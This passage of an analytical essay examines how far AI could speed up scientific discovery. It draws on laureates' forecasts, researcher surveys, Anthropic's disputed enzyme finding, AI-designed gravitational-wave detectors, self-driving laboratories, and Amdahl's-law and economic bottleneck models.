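Hell was more doubtful. He told Grove that a scientist also has to recognise which findings are worthwhile and show how they will change science, and that people have come very close to Nobel-winning discoveries without seeing their importance. The Philadelphia X-ray picture of 1890 is a good example. But noticing that a blemish on a picture matters takes judgement rather than equipment, and AI might get better at it. Hell also said that someone has to confirm the finding in a laboratory, which is harder for software to do.

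Walter Gilbert, who shared the 1980 chemistry prize for work on reading DNA sequences, objected that AI models learn from papers that contain errors. He also said that big discoveries come when an experiment produces a result nobody expected. This second point is a serious problem for AI that only reads the literature, since 19 of the 33 physics discoveries in Schindler's sample were surprises. It is a much smaller problem for AI that directs experiments, because that AI would get the unexpected results too.

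In December 2026, two of that year's medicine laureates said that AI can lead to discoveries as long as researchers use it as a tool and don't rely on it entirely, according to Digital Journal's *AI can be new beginning for science, say Nobel medicine laureates* (2026).

Laureates know what discovery involves in their own fields, but that doesn't make them good at predicting AI. Their remarks are most useful for showing which parts of research they think are difficult. The table sorts the main forecasts by the role AI plays in them. It includes one from Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind, who expects AI systems to move from answering set questions to generating new hypotheses.

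| Forecast | Role of AI | When | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Reasoning: proposes new hypotheses | No date | Someone can test the hypotheses |
| Levitt | Experiments: robots carry out what people design | Under 10 years | Robots can handle every kind of laboratory work |
| Mello | Experiments: runs whole research programmes | Ultimately | AI can choose good questions and control the equipment |
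| Amodei | Reasoning, experiments and new tools | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives | In biology, ideas are scarcer than equipment |
| King | Not specified | 10 to 50 years | Depends on the kind of discovery |
| 91% of Anthropic staff, 39% of US adults | Not specified | By 2030 | Depends on the kind of discovery |

### How scientists were using AI in late 2026

If thinking were the main limit on discovery, AI that helps scientists think should already be producing more discoveries. If testing were the main limit, untested ideas should be piling up, and a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech found some evidence that they are. The study drew on 15 million exchanges with Google's Gemini models, 2,690 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Gamble (2026) discussed it with Mihai Codreanu, the Google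 economist who co-led it, in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*.

The researchers reported saving about 7 hours a week with AI. But 41% said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Just under a quarter said physical experiments or data collection held them back, though about a third did in the physical sciences and engineering.

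Checking the AI's output uses up some of the time the AI saves. According to Gamble, 88% of the scientists spent more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and nearly half spent more than a quarter. Someone who saves 7 hours and spends a quarter of them checking is left with just over 5 hours. What checking involves depends on the field, since a mathematician can go through a proof at a desk but a biologist may have to run a new experiment.

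The backlog is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it would grow if laboratories couldn't keep up with good ideas, but also if AI made it very easy to generate mediocre ones. Codreanu said the study didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that scientists are unlikely to test an AI-generated hypothesis without a good reason to expect a result. About half of the researchers in the Google study said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. This fits Gilbert's worry that researchers who rely on AI will all converge on the same narrow questions.

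AI companies now acknowledge the problem of testing AI-generated ideas. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of them. Stanford HAI found that the clearest AI breakthroughs so far cluster in fields with good existing data, such as structural biology, where AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank.

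Most everyday use of AI in science was still far from discovery. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific use of ChatGPT. Scientists exploring a new direction often let the AI propose what to investigate, but once they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it.

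In the same study, 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it helps them finish tasks faster. All the scientists studied had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academics, so they were probably keener on AI than most scientists. Finishing tasks faster is also a much more modest hope than Amodei's tenfold increase in major discoveries.

AI reasoning has gone furthest in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, about the equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), and two months later AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. Proofs need no instruments and mathematics has no Nobel Prize, so these results are strong evidence of how well AI can reason but weak evidence of how soon it will make discoveries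 that depend on experiments.

### Anthropic's search for the next CRISPR

Anthropic's laboratory is an early test of whether AI can find new tools for biology. The company's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) points out that several of biology's most important techniques began when a scientist noticed something odd in nature. Restriction enzymes, which bacteria use to cut up viral DNA, became a way to splice genes. A heat-resistant enzyme from a Yellowstone hot spring became the basis of modern PCR, and the repeats in bacterial DNA led to CRISPR gene editing. All three techniques led to Nobel Prizes. In spring 2026 Anthropic set up a research group to see whether AI could make such finds systematically, and in September it announced the first one.

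*Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that about 950 copies of Claude, working as agents, searched a massive existing DNA database. After about 21 hours, they had found an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Repeated sequences, arranged somewhat like those of CRISPR, surrounded the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, but Anthropic considered its combination with the repeats new and called it ART (array-associated reverse transcriptases).

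People contributed more than the announcement suggested. Anthropic said that its scientists provided only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. But the technical report, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, describes two phases. In the first, the agents ran the search without human intervention and handed written reports to human reviewers. In the second, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Amodei said that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

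Human scientists carried out all the laboratory work, which had not yet answered the most important questions. The technical report says that the team had not shown the enzyme to be active, and that nobody knows what the system does for the virus. The comparison with CRISPR is therefore based on how the DNA is arranged. Amodei wrote that the system's usefulness for biotechnology, "if any", was not yet clear.

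Some biologists disputed the word "discovery" because they said Claude wasn't first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team hadn't published this, but it had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on those conversations. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, said many people in the field knew about such systems.

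Others thought the find was too small to be called a discovery. In a widely shared post, one biologist wrote that spotting a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. But Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing whom Anthropic quoted in its announcement, called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and said it deserved further investigation.

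For forecasting, the dispute over who was first matters less than the dispute over the size of the discovery. If Claude found the pattern independently, it matched specialists in under a day, which is impressive even if they were first. But Mestre's team came across these enzymes in 2022 and was still working on them in 2026, so finding them was evidently not the slow part. Similarly, 18 years passed between the first sighting of CRISPR repeats and the first good evidence of their function. AI could shorten the search for a function by suggesting candidates and choosing the best experiments, but it had not yet done so with ART.

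## Can AI invent, design and run new scientific tools?

Anthropic's agents were looking for a tool that already existed in nature, but AI can also design tools from scratch. In *Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools* (Nature, 2026), a review of Krauss's book, James Evans argues that new instruments have often sparked breakthroughs. In a line Krauss quotes online, Evans writes that we must build tools to see differently before we can think differently. He argues that AI may contribute most to science by helping to design such tools.

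Evans's argument implies that if AI can design good tools, a high share of Nobel prizes for new tools is a reason to expect more discoveries from AI. The pessimistic reading of the prize counts applies to AI that only reads and reasons, which will miss much of the science that depends on new tools. AI that designs them could speed up both the tools and the discoveries that follow. The size of the benefit depends on how much of the work of making a tool is design, which was nearly all of it for PCR but a small part for LIGO.

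### How AI designed gravitational-wave detectors

In Quanta Magazine's *What happens when AI starts to ask the questions* (2025), the physicist Mario Krenn treats design as a search through an imagined space of all possible physics experiments, where some random spot holds "a fantastic new microscope or gravitational wave detector".

To search for new instrument designs, a computer needs components it can arrange in different layouts, a simulator that calculates how well each layout would work, an objective that turns the result into a score, and a search method. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) used this approach to look for better versions of LIGO, which compares light that has travelled down two long arms.

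The main components are lasers, mirrors and beam splitters, which are partly transparent mirrors. With one laser, two detectors and three mirrors or beam splitters, there are 3,420 possible layouts. With five mirrors or beam splitters, there are about 2.6 million. Each layout also has its own settings, such as how much light each mirror reflects, so trying them one by one is infeasible.

Krenn and colleagues instead started with a large grid in which every cell contains a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. Making a mirror perfectly transparent has the same effect as removing it, so the computer can move from one layout to another by gradually changing numbers. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 of these numbers, and a five-by-five grid has 463.

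The simulator is Finesse, a program that physicists developed for designing gravitational-wave detectors. For each frequency *f*, it calculates the smallest strain the detector could pick up:

$$S(f) = \frac{\text{noise at } f}{\text{response to a gravitational wave at } f}$$

The objective averages this over 100 frequencies, on a logarithmic scale, and adds penalties:

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100} \log S(f_k) + \text{penalties}$$

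Lower scores are better. The penalties exclude designs with enough light to distort the mirrors or overload the light sensor. When the researchers used fewer than 100 frequencies, the search often produced useless designs that scored well because they were extremely sensitive at exactly the tested frequencies.

The search program, Urania, starts with thousands of designs, many of them random. It improves 1,000 at a time by adjusting their parameters in whatever direction lowers the score. It is more likely to pick better designs for further work, adds small random changes to avoid getting stuck, and removes parts that contribute nothing. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time. Urania is a numerical optimiser that has no neural network and does not draw on the scientific literature, so it counts as AI only in a loose sense.

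An AI search found more than 50 detector layouts that beat Voyager, a proposed successor to the current LIGO detectors. Before comparing them, the researchers tuned more than 50 of Voyager's own settings for each purpose, so the remaining gains came from the new layouts.

| What the detector is for | Frequencies (hertz) | Largest gain over Voyager | Largest gain over tuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
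| General use | 20–5,000 | 6.8 times | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the early universe | 10–30 | 9.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 5.0 times | 4.0 times |
| The aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 9.0 times | 5.3 times |

Average gains are smaller. The best supernova design is 1.6 times as sensitive as tuned Voyager across its whole range, and the best design for neutron stars is 4.1 times as sensitive. Even so, a detector that is twice as sensitive can see twice as far in every direction, so the number of events it can detect grows with the cube of the gain. For neutron-star mergers that gives

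$$4.1^3 \approx 69 \text{ times as many events}$$

All these gains are simulated, and nobody has built one of the detectors. The comparison includes quantum noise and laser fluctuations, but not the noise that heat causes in the mirrors. Krenn and colleagues calculated the heat noise for simplified versions of their designs. It was unacceptably high in the designs with very short light paths, which they had to rework. The general-purpose design would still need better mirror coatings to deliver its full benefit at low frequencies.

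Rana Adhikari, a LIGO physicist and one of the three researchers, gives a more modest figure in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. He says LIGO would have been 10 or 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known what the software found. By the same cube rule, that is about a third to a half more detections. This estimate is probably a better guide to what a real detector would gain.

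Adhikari's team needed months to understand one of the designs, which sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before it reached the sensor. The ring seemed to rely on principles that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier to reduce quantum noise, but that no one had tried in an experiment. This supports Amodei's view that some good tools are missing because nobody has thought hard enough about them. Thousands of people had worked on LIGO for decades without using the theory, although it was already in print.

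The search is getting faster. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate the simulator Finesse. Within hours, they used it to find better designs than a direct search had found in five days, although they still checked each one with the slower Finesse. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) adds a method for choices that can't change gradually, such as which material to use. *ADAPT for Science* (2026) has a team of AI agents run the optimisation. Its score still includes only quantum noise and two kinds of laser unsteadiness, so faster searches have not yet brought a more complete assessment of the detector.

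### Microscopes and tabletop experiments

Krenn's group has applied the same approach to microscopes, again in simulation. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, the group's program rediscovered known optical arrangements, including the one behind Stefan Hell's depletion method, and proposed a new layout that should also resolve details finer than Abbe's limit. Rediscovering Hell's arrangement suggests that a computer could have found a prize-winning microscope from physics that was well known before Hell began. But the researchers, unlike Hell, knew what a good answer looked like when they chose the optical components and the program's goal.

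Tabletop experiments are much easier to build, and at least one designed by AI has worked in the lab. In 1993 a team including Anton Zeilinger, who shared the 2022 physics prize, proposed a way to entangle two particles of light that had never interacted. (Entangled particles share a single quantum state, even when they are far apart.) Software from Krenn's group found a simpler arrangement, but it looked so odd that Krenn was sure it was wrong. A team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built it and confirmed in December 2024 that it worked, according to Quanta Magazine.

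Language models may make such designs easier to understand. *Meta-design* (Gragera Garcés, 2026) describes a model that produces blueprints for a whole family of quantum experiments. A physicist can understand a general rule more easily than a hundred separate layouts, and can apply it to larger cases that would take too long to search.

*Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence* (2026), a review published in *Nature* in September, describes the field as moving from tuning a few settings to proposing new layouts. A summary in HotHardware's *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined* says that some of these layouts surpass human designs in precision. For large instruments, this improvement has so far only been calculated.

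### Quieter mirrors at LIGO

Improving an existing instrument is a smaller achievement than inventing one, but researchers can test the improvement on a machine that already works. The best example is also from LIGO.

Ocean waves shake the ground slightly even far inland, and this tilts LIGO's 40-kilogram mirrors. A control system senses the tilt and corrects it, but the corrections add a faster tremble. LIGO (2025) compares this tremble to the faint hiss of noise-cancelling headphones in a quiet room. It falls between 10 and 30 hertz, where the detectors would otherwise pick up heavier black holes and the early stages of a merger.

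Physicists at Caltech and Italy's Gran Sasso Science Institute worked with Google DeepMind to train a program that steadies the mirrors of LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory. They used reinforcement learning. The program practised on dozens of simulated LIGOs at once, gaining points for reducing noise and losing them for adding it. When the team tried it on the real detector in Louisiana, it quieted the mirrors' motion 30 to 100 times more than conventional methods could. *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (2025) reports that noise from the most demanding control loop fell below the quantum back-action limit, which is set by the random push of the laser light on the mirrors. Further improvements to that loop would probably achieve little.

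This result was measured on a Nobel-winning instrument, whereas the new layouts have no such measurements yet. But it is narrow, because the test lasted only an hour and the 30 to 100 figure refers to mirror motion, not to how many black holes LIGO detects. The project was not especially quick either. Although it changed only software, the physicists first approached DeepMind about four years before they published.

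### Engineering molecular tools

Gene editors and the light-gated proteins used in optogenetics are also scientific tools, and they are far easier to make than a detector. A biologist can order the DNA for a new protein, put it into cells and see within weeks whether it works. AI designs for molecular tools have therefore had many more real tests than AI designs for large instruments.

In 2019 Claire Bedbrook, Frances Arnold and colleagues used machine learning to improve channelrhodopsins, the algal proteins that make nerve cells respond to light. They trained a statistical model on 102 versions whose behaviour was already known, and used it to choose new combinations. Three of the resulting proteins produced strong currents in dim light. With one of them, the researchers activated nerve cells in a mouse's brain by shining light through the skull, whereas optogenetics normally requires surgery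 to implant an optical fibre.

The company Profluent did something similar for gene editing, in work published in 2025. It trained a language model on more than a million CRISPR systems from nature and used it to design new editing proteins. The best known, OpenCRISPR-1, differs from the standard Cas9 protein by about 400 amino acids, far more than a biologist would try to change by hand. In human cells, it edited the intended sites about as often as Cas9 did, and the wrong sites about 95% less often.

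Both projects improved a tool that people had already discovered. Neither model could have generated the idea that a protein from a pond alga might control nerve cells, because that idea was not in its training data or its objective. This matters for forecasts about prizes, since committees usually reward the first tool of a kind, but it matters less for discovery in general. A light-gated protein that works without surgery may let biologists do experiments that were impractical before.

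### Self-driving laboratories

A new tool is of little use until someone runs experiments with it, and laboratories already have more experiments to run than they can handle. They have confirmed fewer than 0.2% of the new crystals that Google DeepMind predicted, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's *从“工具”到“搭档” AI应怎样助力科研* (2026). Self-driving laboratories are one way to work through this backlog. In these laboratories, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, an instrument measures the result, and the software uses the result to choose the next experiment.

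The time this takes is roughly

$$\text{total time} = \text{number of rounds} \times \text{time per round}$$

Better choices reduce the number of rounds, and robots reduce the time that each one takes.

Omar Yaghi's account of making a record crystal with ChatGPT's help is mostly about choices. The work took three rounds in two weeks. About five days a round is not unusually fast for this kind of chemistry, but it is surprising that three rounds were enough, because this type of material, which can pull carbon dioxide from the air, used to take years to develop. According to Grove, Yaghi told the Lindau meeting that his whole laboratory now uses AI with robots. In an earlier talk reported by Sun (2025), he described how a group of AI agents used robots to design and run hundreds of experiments on COF-323, a porous material that is notoriously hard to crystallise, and turned it from a shapeless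 powder into crystals within days.

Both stories come from Yaghi's talks, but similar results have appeared in journals. A system called LFAST, reported in 2026, also makes porous crystals. A language model searched the literature for promising recipes, a robot tried them in batches of up to 96, and X-ray measurements showed how well each had crystallised. For one benchmark material, crystallinity was about 350% higher than in earlier reports. In separate work, four batches of recipes led to a crystal nobody had made before. Another system, MARS, took ten rounds to shift the colour of light-emitting nanocrystals from green to blue (from 523 to 460 nanometres) by adjusting their recipe. In 2025 a third, ChemAgents, tested 100 random metal mixtures and used the results to find a good catalyst among 553,401 possibilities.

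All three had a single number to improve, such as crystallinity or colour, and a machine that could measure it quickly. Self-driving laboratories clearly work in those conditions. They are less useful when nobody knows what to measure. For example, a system told to maximise crystallinity in 1982 would probably have thrown away Dan Shechtman's quasicrystal, because its pattern broke the accepted rules for what a crystal was.

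Most self-driving laboratories handle liquids and powders, but robots are beginning to assemble instruments too. *Robotic lab sets up and runs optics experiments on demand* (Chu, 2026) describes a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology where robots rearrange the optical equipment to suit each experiment. If this becomes reliable, a program like Krenn's could propose a tabletop layout, have it built, and learn from how the real version differed from the simulation. The MIT scientists say only that full automation could come "one day".

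People still do a great deal of the work. In the LFAST work, they set the goal and the limits, maintained the robot, dealt with anything unexpected and checked the chemistry. *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (张, 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which Biomni, an AI system for biologists, planned a gene-editing experiment from start to finish. Biomni chose the DNA sequence to insert, the way to assemble the pieces, the steps for growing the bacteria and a test of whether the insertion had worked, but it did none of the bench work. In the same article, Ross King warns that AI-written protocols look complete but are often unreliable. He compares following one to an inexperienced cook attempting a soufflé from a recipe.

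Some researchers have responded by having AI monitor experiments while people carry them out. Scientists at Stanford and Princeton developed LabOS, which connects AI agents to smart glasses. The person at the bench stays in control, while the system offers guidance and warns them if the experiment goes wrong. This seems a sensible compromise for biology, where much of the skill is never written down.

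AI can also misinterpret results. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new inorganic materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and argued that none of the materials was new. The robots had worked, but the software had probably mistaken slightly disordered versions of known compounds for new ones.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and often give only part of the answer. Faster robots help more with the slowness than with the incomplete answers.

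### What a design does not supply

Someone still has to make the parts for an instrument that AI designs. The Australian National University spent three years developing and applying new coatings for just two of LIGO's beam splitters (ANU, 2026). The best general-purpose design from Krenn and colleagues also needs coatings. Researchers suggested solving another of LIGO's problems with an off-the-shelf thermal camera, and one of them said a fix that needed no new technology was "almost unheard of" for the instrument (Kuthunur, 2026). AI could help to develop better coatings, but that would be a separate research project with its own rounds of making and measuring.

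Getting funding also takes time. A biomedical grant takes 12 to 18 months, according to Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, and LIGO waited far longer for approval. A convincing simulation might shorten the argument over whether an instrument will work, but it wouldn't settle whether a government should spend a billion dollars on it.

If new sites are scarce, designers can plan instruments for existing ones. Krenn and colleagues limited their detectors to LIGO's present arm length of 4 km, and they think most of the designs would fit the existing sites without extreme changes. It is harder to design around a lack of samples. Svante Pääbo could not have read the genomes of extinct humans without their bones, and even a better microscope needs a well-prepared specimen.

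Calibration is more promising for AI. Real mirrors never match their specifications exactly, so Krenn and colleagues randomly changed every number in their designs by between one part in 100,000 and one part in 1,000. The detectors became less sensitive, even after retuning, but not unreasonably so. Software can do much of that retuning. The LIGO controller is one example, and HotHardware reports that physicists at Fermilab use AI to adjust the settings of the Mu2e experiment.

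The need for a good simulator is the most serious limit on invention by AI. Krenn and colleagues say their method needs a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, a huge space to search and a clear objective. *Designing particle physics experiments with artificial intelligence* recommends detector design as a task for AI because the physics is well understood and the simulations are reliable. A simulator doesn't have to be right about everything the instrument will find. LIGO's designers understood lasers and mirrors well enough to build a machine that detected a merger of two black holes, which nobody had observed before.

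But the simulator has to be right about how the instrument works, and some prize-winning tools depended on effects nobody could have programmed in. A simulation based on 1970s theory would have ruled out the ice films used in cryo-electron microscopy, and no simulator in 1995 could have included the light-switched proteins that Eric Betzig's microscope needed.

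## How far does the share of tool prizes limit the pace of AI discovery?

The share of Nobel Prizes that went to tools has little bearing on whether AI will make one Nobel-level discovery by 2030, because one discovery could come from reasoning alone. It matters much more for whether AI will compress decades of science into a few years, because most kinds of discovery would have to speed up, including those that depend on new equipment.

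### One discovery or many

Suppose AI systems work on 200 important open problems and have a 2% chance of solving each one by 2030. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 98\%$$

If AI can solve only the problems that need only theory, and these make up 18% of the total, as in Greenwald's sample, 36 problems remain. The expected number of discoveries falls from 4 to 0.7, but the probability of at least one falls only to 52%. With a list five times as long, that probability would still be 97%.

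The numbers are invented, and real chances aren't independent, because a general weakness in AI reasoning would affect every problem at once. But a huge number of attempts that each take little compute is realistic. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open mathematical problems and in October 2026 released 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 sets of results. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If physics has problems that are as easy for AI to solve, a theory of Nobel importance could exist by 2030, though experimenters might need decades to confirm it.

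One such theory would do almost nothing to fulfil a forecast that AI will compress decades of progress into a few years. Dario Amodei predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further in December 2026, saying one year of AI-assisted research could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress*.

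### How much faster could one project go?

Many steps in a project have to wait for earlier ones. Nobody can analyse a detector's data before someone has built the detector. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains when part of it runs faster, also applies here. Suppose a project takes time *T*, and AI makes a fraction *p* of that time go *s* times as fast. The project now takes

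$$(1-p)\,T + \frac{pT}{s}$$

Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speed-up:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

However large *s* becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

IceCube took 25 years from Francis Halzen's 1988 sketch to the first detections of high-energy neutrinos in 2013, by Fattaruso's dates. Nobody has measured how much of that time was thinking. If it was 20%, unlimited intelligence would have made the project 1.25 times as fast:

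$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.2} = 1.25$$

It would still have taken 20 years. Doubling the speed of everything except the thinking would have helped more, cutting the total to 15 years.

The same calculation works for the instruments whose histories divide fairly cleanly into a period of conceiving the instrument and a period of building, funding and testing it. In this table, unlimited intelligence removes the first period and leaves the second unchanged.

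| Tool | Conception | Building, funding and trial | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIGO | 6 years | 43 years | 1.1 times |
| Localisation microscopy | About 2 years | 11 years | 1.2 times |
| Depletion microscopy | About 4 years | 6 years | 1.7 times |
| Optical tweezers | 8 years | 8 years | 2 times |

These figures are probably too low, because some of the building time was spent thinking. If better thinking had cut the building time by a third, each speed-up would be 50% larger, reaching 1.7 for LIGO and 3 for optical tweezers, both still far below 10.

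For a tenfold speed-up, AI must accelerate the work that takes up at least 90% of a project's time. For a hundredfold speed-up, the low end of Altman's range, that share rises to at least 99%, which leaves at most about five weeks of a ten-year project that AI can't speed up. Altman accepts that a drug candidate found within weeks would still face trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval, so his range makes more sense for finding candidates than for curing patients.

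Amdahl's law limits how soon a project finishes, but not how many projects can run at once. If governments paid for ten observatories like IceCube instead of one, they could eventually have all ten, even if each took as long to build as before. But this wouldn't make a forecast for the next 5 to 10 years more likely to come true, because most observatories begun today would open after that period.

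### How much faster could a whole field go?

Separate projects mostly don't have to wait for one another, so their rates add. Suppose a fraction *q* of discoveries starts to come *s* times as often while the rest come at their old rate. The total rate is then multiplied by

$$qs + (1 - q)$$

Greenwald attributes 18% of the awards to theory. If theory alone went ten times as fast, the total rate of discovery would be 0.18 × 10 + 0.82, or 2.6 times the old rate. Theory and work with existing methods, neither of which needed a new method, together account for 42% of the awards. If all of that work went ten times as fast, the total rate would be 4.8 times the old rate.

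The result differs a good deal between fields.

| What goes ten times as fast | Physics | Chemistry | Medicine | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Theory and work with existing methods | 4.5 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.8 |

Medicine gains the least if AI speeds up only theory, and the most if it also speeds up experiments with standard equipment. So a forecast about biology, such as Amodei's, depends more on progress in running ordinary experiments than on progress in theory.

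Unlike Amdahl's law, this sum has no ceiling. The total would rise tenfold if theory alone went about 50 times as fast, or if theory and work with existing methods both went about 22 times as fast. But if theory alone went even ten times as fast, the total would be 2.6 times as large and theory would make up 69% of it. Physicists with ten times as many theories and no more measurements wouldn't necessarily understand nature 2.6 times as quickly.

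### Where these estimates could go wrong

The figure of 4.8 is probably too high, because experiments with existing tools still take time. If thinking takes half the time in such projects, even unlimited intelligence can only double their speed. If theory becomes ten times as fast, work with existing methods becomes twice as fast and everything else stays the same, the overall pace of discovery is 2.9 times the old rate.

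Zitnik contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer as soon as it has one. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey of researchers by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found AI less helpful in the laboratory.

Easy results may also run out. If existing data and tools hold enough undiscovered results to last 50 years at the old pace, a tenfold pace would exhaust them in 5. After that, discoveries could come only as fast as new tools and data made them possible. A burst of AI discoveries in the next few years would therefore be weak evidence that the pace will last. In *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, cpwalker asks whether AI will produce self-reinforcing growth or easy gains that then level off.

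Smith (2026), in *A golden age of science is coming*, is more hopeful. He recalls that many researchers recently thought science was running out of accessible ideas, since it took ever more people to keep up progress. He argues that AI can do things that human researchers can't, even in groups. If so, more results are within AI's reach than those researchers thought, but nobody knows how many more.

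The simple sum also leaves out the effect of new tools on later reasoning. Greenwald found that prize-winning methods often produced data nobody had been able to imagine, which inspired new theories. The tools on Krauss's list led to many later discoveries. If toolmaking stays slow, theory will eventually slow down too, because theorists will have nothing new to explain.

Theory also contributes to new tools. Greenwald found that existing theories had often been essential to developing the winning methods. Albert Michelson, who won the 1907 physics prize for his precise optical instruments, designed them partly to detect the ether, a substance that physicists thought carried light waves. He and Edward Morley found no sign of it, but the mistaken theory had still given Michelson a reason to build good instruments. If AI makes theory easier to produce, some tools could therefore arrive sooner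 too. The estimates above leave out this effect.

### Economists on bottlenecks in research

Amdahl's law and the adding of rates look like rival theories, but they are special cases of the same formula. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a collection of tasks and combines what gets done on each one, *r*, into a generalised mean:

$$\text{rate of progress} \propto \left(\text{average of } r^{\theta}\right)^{1/\theta}$$

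The number θ (theta) describes how much speed at one task can make up for slowness at another. When θ is 1, the formula is an ordinary average, so gains add. When θ is −1, the formula is the harmonic mean, which gives Amdahl's law. The lower θ is, the more the slowest task limits the pace. The table shows the overall result when half of the equally weighted tasks improve and the rest do not.

| θ | Type of mean | Half the tasks 10 times as productive | Half the tasks infinitely productive |
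|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 5.5 times | No limit |
| 0 | Geometric | 3.2 times | No limit |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| −∞ | Smallest value | No gain | No gain |

Much of the disagreement about AI and science is in effect about θ. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, multiplies together the productivity of four stages: finding questions, finding ideas, designing and testing. Oettl says that a bottleneck at any stage constrains the whole process, but in a product, even if testing never improves, a tenfold gain at any other stage raises the total tenfold. That seems too optimistic for a laboratory that already has more hypotheses than it can test.

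The best available estimate of θ, about −1 for the typical field, comes from a 2019 study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones. They inferred it from how results varied with the people on a team, not the machines, so it may not apply to AI.

Benjamin Jones sets θ at −1 and calculates what would happen if the machines researchers already use became infinitely good. Equipment, materials and buildings account for about a third of research spending, so Amdahl's law alone would give a gain of 1.5 times. A laboratory could also move the money it saved to the remaining tasks, which would multiply the gain by another 1.5, to 2.25 times. If AI could do only half of the machines' tasks, because telescopes, centrifuges and similar equipment do the rest, the total gain would be 1.44 times.

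The gains become much larger when AI also takes over tasks that people do now, and they depend more on how many tasks it can do than on how well it does them. If machines were infinitely good and took over a quarter of the human tasks, progress would be 4 times as fast. With half of the tasks it would be 9 times as fast, and with 90% it would be 225 times as fast. Benjamin Jones concludes that Amodei's "country of geniuses" would not bring a tenfold acceleration if computers couldn't do more than half of researchers' tasks.

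These higher figures require AI to make telescopes and particle accelerators infinitely good, which is a strong assumption. If half of the non-labour spending goes on things AI can't improve, the gain from taking over half the human tasks falls from 9 times to 4. Taking over all the human tasks gives a gain of 36 times if money can buy more of the scarce equipment. If it can't, as when everyone has to wait for the same cells to grow, the limit is 6 times. So the need for equipment doesn't by itself rule out a tenfold acceleration, but it might where more money can't speed up the work.

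The limits also differ sharply between fields. Benjamin Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics, where nearly every task is thinking, and possibly modest ones in particle physics and drug development. Recent mathematical records fit that expectation. In a table of the largest known networks of certain kinds, DeBardeleben counts 192 new records between January and early October 2026, affecting 80 of the table's 126 entries. The burst coincided with the arrival of better AI systems, but gaps in the older records make comparison with earlier years uncertain.

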